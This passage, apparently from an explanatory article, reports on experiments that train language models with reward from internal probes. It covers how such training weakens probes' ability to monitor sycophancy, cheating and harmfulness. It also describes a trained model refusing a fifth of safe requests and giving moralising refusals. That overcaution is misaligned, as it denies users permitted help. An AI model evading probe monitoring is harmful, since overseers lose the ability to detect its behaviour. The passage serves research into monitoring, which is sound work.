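| None | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% |
| Signal passes through the probe | 0.16 | 0.64 | 98% |
| Reward from an unchanging copy of the model | 0.01 | 0.84 | 80% |

The last two rows differ in more than one way, since the reward used a difference in means instead of a trained probe. But when the researchers used the same probe as a reward, its AUROC also stayed around 0.85. The main cause of the damage therefore seems to be the signal passing through the probe.

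The reward made answers much less harmful, but the model also refused a fifth of safe requests. With longer training, its answers became long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which score well for harmlessness but don't help the user. Each setting was run only once.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) report a worse outcome on similar number puzzles in a student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*. Their probe identified a small model's correct solutions almost perfectly, but performance collapsed when they included the probe in the reward. A probe can therefore be very accurate on a model's ordinary activations and still make a bad training target.

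Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that some researchers treat training on internal signals as taboo because it could leave them unable to monitor a model. Booth also reports that Goodfire has tested its method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Goodfire expects larger models to have cleaner internal representations, which would make the signals easier to read. But larger models might equally have more ways to represent a concept without a probe detecting it.

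A new probe could still detect sycophancy, cheating and harmfulness in the language models that Fel and colleagues had trained. This lets developers keep monitoring the models, but it also means that the training changed how the models used these concepts without removing them. If a model's weights are open, someone who alters its activations may therefore be able to bring the behaviour back, as with refusal.
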